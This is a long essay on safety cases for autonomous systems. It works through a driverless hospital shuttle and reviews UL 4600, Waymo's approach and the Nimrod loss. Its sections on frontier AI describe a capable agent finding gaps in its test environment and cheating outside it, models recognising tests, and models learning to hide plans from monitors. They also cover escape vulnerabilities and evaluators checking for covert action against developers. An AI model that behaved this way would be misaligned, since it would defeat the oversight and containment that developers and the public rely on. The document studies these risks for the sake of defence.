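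A test environment limits what an agent can do, much as a runtime monitor limits a car's driving software. But unlike driving software, which does not look for gaps in its monitor, a capable agent may find gaps in the test environment while pursuing its task. Engineers therefore cannot estimate the risk of harm by multiplying the chance that the agent attempts something harmful by the chance that the environment fails to contain it, because a more capable agent makes both more likely. They also have to recheck the environment whenever the agent improves. Jingxuan He, one of the researchers who built the test OpenAI was using, had expected models to cheat and designed a way to detect it. He told Doan and Anderson that models had previously cheated only inside the test environment.

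Realistic tests of the robot neurosurgeon were dangerous to the patient, whereas testing here endangered companies that had no part in it. A developer therefore needs evidence before the first test that the containment works, and cannot wait until it decides on public release.

### What evaluators inside the laboratories could add

Outside evaluators have usually had brief access to a nearly finished model. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR had ten business days and used five tasks. METR (2026) did not try to assess the model's alignment, and Anthropic could edit the summary's text before METR approved it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss weaknesses in a company's procedures, and a model may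 recognise that it is being tested.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company and can follow a model through training and internal use. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

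This access could provide evidence with a likelihood ratio far from one, because evaluators can see training rewards, written reasoning and intermediate versions that public tests don't reveal. They can also check whether a company's list of incidents is complete. California's regulators had no assurance that their evidence was complete when they relied on Cruise for information about its crash. The state has now sued OpenAI, alleging that 80 incidents show a loss of control.

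The terms limit how much the public can learn. Apollo's access at OpenAI covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI chooses which employees the evaluators may speak to. OpenAI is not allowed to hide information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can restrict the supporting evidence Apollo publishes. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

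METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could have helped competitors. In a German version of its summary, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

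That makes the evaluators' independence important. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and already had a business partnership with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

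Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove in public reports. It warns that this arrangement may achieve little if the findings do not affect development decisions. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work under voluntary agreements. Unlike the FAA, they have no power to reverse a step, and the companies still decide whether to pause.

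## What a credible safety case must contain

Outside evaluators can check a safety claim only if the developer has stated it and identified the evidence for it. A safety case does this for a whole system. Tate (2019) writes in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, that "a pile of evidence is not an argument". A developer with good simulation results, track tests and a year of clean field records still has to explain why these justify running the system on a particular street next month.

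### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety cases for autonomous systems for the research laboratory of Britain's Ministry of Defence. In their notation, a claim is a statement about the system, evidence consists of facts, and an argument is the reasoning by which the evidence justifies the claim. The claim "The system is adequately safe" is too vague for evidence to support or refute, so the developer breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can directly support or refute each one. A defeater is a specific reason why a step in the case might be false.

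Take an invented hospital that wants a driverless shuttle to run a loop between its car park and its main entrance, at up to 10 miles per hour. A dangerous failure is an occasion when the shuttle, left to itself, would not stop for somebody in its path. Part of the safety case might look like this:

- Claim: the shuttle hits and injures somebody on no more than one loop in 100,000.
  - Argument: it does so only after a dangerous failure, and few dangerous failures injure anyone.
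  - Claim: a dangerous failure happens on no more than one loop in 5,000.
    - Evidence: track tests with dummies, then the record of loops on the real route.
    - Defeater: the log might miss some failures.
    - Answer: staff regularly stage failures with a dummy and check that the log records them.
  - Claim: no more than one dangerous failure in 20 injures anyone.
    - Evidence: recordings of people near other slow vehicles, who usually step aside in time.
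    - Defeater: hospital patients may move more slowly than the people in the recordings.
    - Answer: none yet.

Both defeaters here are "undercutting", meaning they give a reason to doubt a claim without showing it is false. A video of the shuttle repeatedly failing to stop for people would be a "rebutting" defeater, because it gives a reason to believe the opposite. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest finding defeaters by writing a counter-case, which tries to refute the claim.

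### From the route to the evidence

The case must begin with limits on use. The shuttle runs only on this loop, in daylight, above freezing. The operator must also know how often each condition occurs. In this example, cameras show that somebody steps into the shuttle's path on one lap in ten. The shuttle must also notice when it has left its operational domain. Koopman and Wagner count whether a self-driving car can do this among the basic uncertainties about such cars, because a car may not recognise that a situation is unforeseen.

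Someone other than the operator should set the acceptable level of risk before the tests. The hospital bases its figure of one in 100,000 on the record of its human-driven minibus. It sets a separate limit for passenger injuries, in line with Koopman's proposal.

If nobody has listed a hazard, the case will contain no claim or evidence about it. The outline above covers only people in the shuttle's path. A passenger may also fall when the shuttle brakes hard, a door may close on somebody's arm, and a stalled shuttle may block an ambulance. Whenever a developer splits a claim into parts, somebody has to justify why the parts cover everything. Bloomfield and colleagues call this justification a side claim. They often leave side claims out of their templates for brevity, but say that a real case must set them out in full.

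For each claim, the case should also state how independent its evidence is of the other evidence in the case. Suppose the simulator and the track tests both copy movements that the hospital's cameras recorded in summer. Neither will include people hurrying under umbrellas, so their agreement is weak evidence about how the system behaves in rain. The case should list this gap, and others like it, as open defeaters.

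Evidence about how a system reaches its decisions can help predict its behaviour in situations the tests did not cover. Tate wants the system to behave correctly for the right reasons, because those reasons carry over to untested situations. His example is PilotNet, an Nvidia neural network that steers a car directly from camera images. An analysis of which pixels affected its steering found that it almost ignored the road surface and relied on features that mark the road's edges. A good record on roads with clear edges would therefore be weak evidence that it can steer safely when snow covers them.

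### The shuttle in three stages

Before any stage begins, the operator has only the track tests. The shuttle stopped for a dummy 300 times out of 300, so by the zero-failure bound it fails in no more than 1% of such encounters, at 95% confidence. If the track resembles the route and an encounter occurs on one loop in ten, that means at most one dangerous failure in 1,000 loops, which is five times the limit in the safety case. The operator expects the shuttle to do much better, but the tests do not rule out a rate that high.

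The hospital therefore limits each stage so that it would cause no more than 0.15 injuries on average, even at the highest failure rate consistent with the evidence.

| Stage | Supervision | Shuttles | Loops allowed | Worst rate of dangerous failures left open at the start | Average injuries at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An attendant on board, who can brake | 1 | 4,000 | 1 in 1,000 loops | 0.02 |
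| 2 | One remote supervisor per shuttle | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 1,333 loops | 0.15 |
| 3 | One remote supervisor for all shuttles | 4 | 8,000 | 1 in 2,667 loops | 0.15 |

At the worst rate, the first stage would have four dangerous failures. If the attendant prevents nine in ten of the resulting collisions and one in 20 of the rest injures somebody, the stage would cause 0.02 injuries on average. The operator assumes that the remote supervisors prevent no collisions, since a bad connection could delay their response. Tate argues that a system that works with people in real time needs a more sophisticated safety case than a fully autonomous system does.

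A record of n loops without a dangerous failure supports an upper bound of 3/n on the rate of dangerous failures per loop. Another n loops would therefore contain at most three dangerous failures on average, and 3/20 is 0.15. Each stage without an attendant can therefore be as long as the whole record before it. At 40 loops a day for each shuttle, the first stage takes 100 days and the others take 50 days each.

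The loops with an attendant count in full only if the attendant's braking does not hide the shuttle's failures. Whenever the attendant brakes, an outside reviewer studies the recording and counts a dangerous failure unless the shuttle would clearly have stopped by itself. The operator has no say in that decision. The hospital and the reviewer receive the raw logs every day, so, unlike California's regulators with Cruise, they do not depend on the operator to report bad news.

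The leading indicator is a close pass, in which the shuttle moves faster than walking pace within a metre of somebody. The operator predicts two close passes per 1,000 loops, based on the track tests and the first stage. If there are six in any block of 1,000, the attendants return. If the prediction is right, each block has only a 1.7% chance of reaching six, but the chance of at least one false alarm over the 12 blocks of the last two stages is 18%. If the true rate is three times the prediction, each block has a 55% chance of reaching six.

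Suppose the sixth close pass comes after only 700 loops of the second stage. None of the six injured anyone, and the shuttle has had no dangerous failure. But five of the six close passes happened at a new pick-up point, where people step out from between parked vans. The safety case assumed the shuttle could see anyone approaching its path from at least 10 metres away, which is no longer true.

The attendants come back, the hospital bans parking at the pick-up point, and the operator lowers the speed there to 5 miles per hour. The operator argues that these changes can only make the spot safer, so the 4,700 clean loops should still count. A reviewer objects that impatient drivers may overtake such a slow shuttle and swerve towards the people waiting. The hospital requires 500 more loops with attendants watching for this. The attendants see no such overtaking, and the second stage resumes.

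Before the first stage, the operator and the hospital also agree on rules for updates. A new passenger display does not affect the record. The service returns to the first stage after a change to the software that detects people or plans the shuttle's path, unless the old and new versions behave alike on the recorded loops. If they do, the operator may count as much of the old record as the comparison justifies.

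A single dangerous failure ends the programme, and the operator then has to write a new case that discloses the old one. The rule is strict because a shuttle whose true failure rate is one in 5,000 loops already has a 4% chance of completing all 16,000 loops without a failure, and a second attempt on the same terms would raise that chance to about 8%.

Stopping rules must also cover alarms that nobody can explain in time. OpenAI adopted such a rule for its AI agents in August 2026. If an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power the monitored models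 need.

If the shuttles complete all three stages without a dangerous failure, the bound on dangerous failures falls to one in about 5,300 loops. If one dangerous failure in 20 causes an injury, the bound on injuries is one in about 107,000 loops, just inside the limit. But nobody has yet answered the defeater about slow-moving patients. If one dangerous failure in five causes an injury, the bound is one injury in about 27,000 loops, almost four times the rate the limit allows, and the case fails. More loops would help, but a study of how patients move near vehicles would probably be quicker.

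### What the published frameworks add

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists many topics the case must address. The developer decides what level of risk is acceptable and which tests to run, but must justify these choices and have an independent assessor check the case. This flexibility allows the standard to cover both delivery robots and trucks, but it also allows a developer to choose a weak target and defend it well.

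UL 4600 also connects the case with operation through safety performance indicators, each of which belongs to one claim and has a threshold. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) explains that crossing the threshold means the claim is false. In the shuttle example, the close passes would falsify a claim about how often the shuttle comes near people, although they injured nobody. Koopman and Wagner suggest another indicator from road tests for the feedback in their positive trust balance, the ratio of near misses to crashes that only the operator prevented.

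*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023), which describes Waymo's approach, takes "absence of unreasonable risk" as the top-level goal. It sorts hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's hardware and software architecture, its behavior in traffic, or the running of the service, such as helping passengers after a breakdown. It then assesses the credibility of the argument separately from that of the evidence. This separation is useful because a flaw in either can undermine the safety case, even when the other is sound.

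Waymo treats approval as a recurring decision and uses field data when reviewing the next software release. A 2025 follow-up paper sets out criteria for approving each release. These papers describe how the company decides, but Waymo has not published the complete safety case for any release, so outsiders can judge the method more easily than any particular decision.

Tate, writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, works backwards from the decision to approve a system. The approving official needs a convincing case, which requires certain evidence. That evidence requires certain measurements, and those require instruments inside the system. He concludes that a new test method counts as progress only if it helps people make convincing cases for autonomous systems. One of his examples is a tool from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that uses simulations to find regions where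 a small change in conditions causes a large change in performance. Testers can then concentrate on those regions while still covering the rest.

He also wants a single case to cover safety, security and reliability, because the features that make autonomous systems unpredictable cause problems for all three. He asserts this without proof, but the shuttle example supports it. An attacker who blinds the cameras can cause the same collision as a software fault, and a safety case written separately from the security case might assume that nobody will try.

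### Cases for AI models

For AI models, the first difficulty is deciding which activity the safety case covers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy. Development includes design, training and adding safeguards, and deployment includes release to certain users or use on certain real tasks. A single model could therefore need separate cases for training, use by the company's staff and release to the public.

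A developer can make a safety case in roughly four ways. It can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, that it would not try, or that other AI systems with trustworthy judgement consider it safe. The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it may not hold for the next model. The argument from safeguards needs evidence that containment works, which the incidents of 2026 made harder to supply. To show that the model would not try, a developer needs evidence that would be hard for a deceptive model to produce. If the developer relies on other AI systems, it must show that their judgement can be trusted.

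*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for general-purpose models as still new, and seeks to rethink the foundations of these cases by drawing on how safety-critical industries use them. In those industries, a safety case covers a system in a given context, but general-purpose models largely lack such a context.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposed that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that the documents can soon be as rigorous as safety cases for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

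The documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures. Developers should track how often models recognise tests, set thresholds that block a run, and store the agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter. The automated graders that reward a model should not see its written reasoning, so that the model does not learn to hide its plans from monitors. This keeps one kind of evidence independent of the training, much as engineers keep test data out of the training set.

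Several measures reduce the risk that a team will talk itself into a conclusion. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines, someone outside the team that wrote the safety case must look for flaws in it and write a dissent report, and the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the case's contents. The company must also have a plan ready to pause all affected training immediately if a new problem might invalidate the case.

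These rules are demanding, at least on paper. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz is unsure that they would be enough, but thinks they would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them. However, the rules cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment, and the people who can veto a training run work for the company conducting it.

OpenAI resumed training its frontier models on 1 October, after adding safeguards and cutting off internet access. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, as Singh notes in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Each vulnerability is a possible defeater for the claim that the models cannot escape. The overall safety case could still hold, since monitoring might catch a model that did. But outsiders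 found these weaknesses after the company had judged it safe to resume, which is a strong argument for independent review before a training run begins.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). During training, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it has its strongest models attack the isolation. As a model gains access to real systems, the company relies more on the model's alignment and on controls around it. The evidence that justified one stage is not enough for the next because, for example, a model that behaved well without internet access had no chance to misuse it.

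OpenAI has since proposed a kind of exposure cap for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before any model crosses a set capability level. The criteria for the first level would concern how well people can monitor the model.

The proposal would measure models against the cap using perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Two models could have the same perplexity and very different abilities, so the cap would depend heavily on the other evaluations. The proposal does not specify who would enforce it.

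### Putting a number on confidence

A safety case written before release goes out of date as evidence comes in. If assessors express their confidence only in words, an indicator can only refute a claim or leave it unchanged, and a long period of good performance affects the case only when experts next review it. Herd and Heinemann propose expressing confidence in each claim as a number and updating it continuously. Their example, run in a simulator, is a program that detects traffic cones at roadworks.

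They use subjective logic, a form of calculation that divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations in favour of the claim and s against it, and the usual settings,

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

In tests before use, the program found 2,334 cones and missed 106. These results give a belief of 95.6% that its performance is adequate, a disbelief of 4.3% and an uncertainty of 0.1%. Herd and Heinemann then add some uncertainty for doubts about the test data, but the calculation below leaves out this addition.

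During operation, a monitor examines ten frames of video at a time. A frame counts against the claim if the program misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. If two of the ten frames are bad, the monitor's disbelief for that window is 2/12, or about 17%. The method first adds the ten frames to the earlier observations, which lowers the belief only from 95.58% to 95.51%. As a penalty, it then moves a share of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the monitor's disbelief. If that share is exactly 17%, the belief drops to about 80%. Each later window with no bad frames adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, so getting back to 95% would take about 750 such windows.

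Ordinary Bayesian updating would not produce such a drop in confidence. Herd and Heinemann deliberately depart from it because they want a violation to prompt immediate action and they treat a window without violations as weak evidence. An operator could respond to a large rise in disbelief by calling for more human supervision. To stop the system from switching back and forth, Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when lower confidence persists for a set period.

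The method is promising as an alarm, but the number it produces is harder to defend as a degree of confidence. The formula treats the share of cones found as the probability that the claim is true. If the claim were that the program finds 99% of cones, 106 misses in 2,440 would almost certainly refute it, but the formula would still give a belief of 95.6%. The update also adds frames of video to a count of cones, and it assumes that successive windows are independent, although they may show the same cones. Herd and Heinemann plan to relax that assumption. On a real road, the monitor also has no list of the cones that the program missed.

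Confidence in the whole case also depends on how its claims are related. Suppose a case needs ten claims to be true and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the assessor should be about 60% confident in all ten. If they are all true or false together, the figure is 95%, and if no two can be false together, it is 50%. Somebody has to choose among these assumptions, usually with little evidence. None of the figures allows for a hazard that everyone overlooked.

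Researchers disagree about whether such calculations belong in a safety case. Littlewood and Strigini favour stating probabilities explicitly. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the "calculus of confidence" as very much a research topic, and expect that assessors will often just judge whether each defeater still matters. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed techniques in 2017, showed that they can give implausible results, and found little evidence that any of them would be trustworthy when working engineers use them.

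Each position is reasonable for some parts of a case. The shuttle's failure rate comes from counting loops, and assessors can state the assumptions behind it. A claim of 93% confidence that the hazard list is complete would be little more than a guess, and multiplying it by the failure rate would make the result look more exact than it is.

### Cases written to reach a conclusion

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached an air duct that was very hot. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier, and it should have identified this danger.

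The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of the Nimrod for the British government, and his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise.

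Thirty years of flying was evidence of safety, but it could not show that each remaining hazard was acceptable. It also made people less inclined to look. A good operating record can therefore weaken a safety case if people treat it as a reason not to examine the remaining hazards. A robotaxi company with hundreds of millions of good miles and an AI company whose agents have behaved well for a year face the same temptation.

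Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the more general criticism in 2011 that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. She argued that analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. Tate's test of progress has a related weakness, because an argument can become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

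Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" and thought they should be shorter, easier to understand and written by the people who operate the system. According to JA1002, a software reliability standard that Tate quotes, engineers should develop the case while they make design decisions, not as a "retrospective justification of the solution". If the shuttle's engineers had asked early on at what distance the cameras needed to detect a person, the hospital might have kept vans away from the pick-up point from the start.

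Defeaters, counter-cases and dissent reports give somebody the job of disagreeing. They can turn into paperwork too, particularly when the dissenter reports to the person who wants the approval. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticised for failing to do its job properly. A regulator could check whether dissent has any effect by counting the stages, dates or limits it has changed. In a useful dissent report at the hospital, the dissenter would probably begin by pointing out that nobody has measured how quickly patients can get out of the way, and ask why the second stage should start before someone has.
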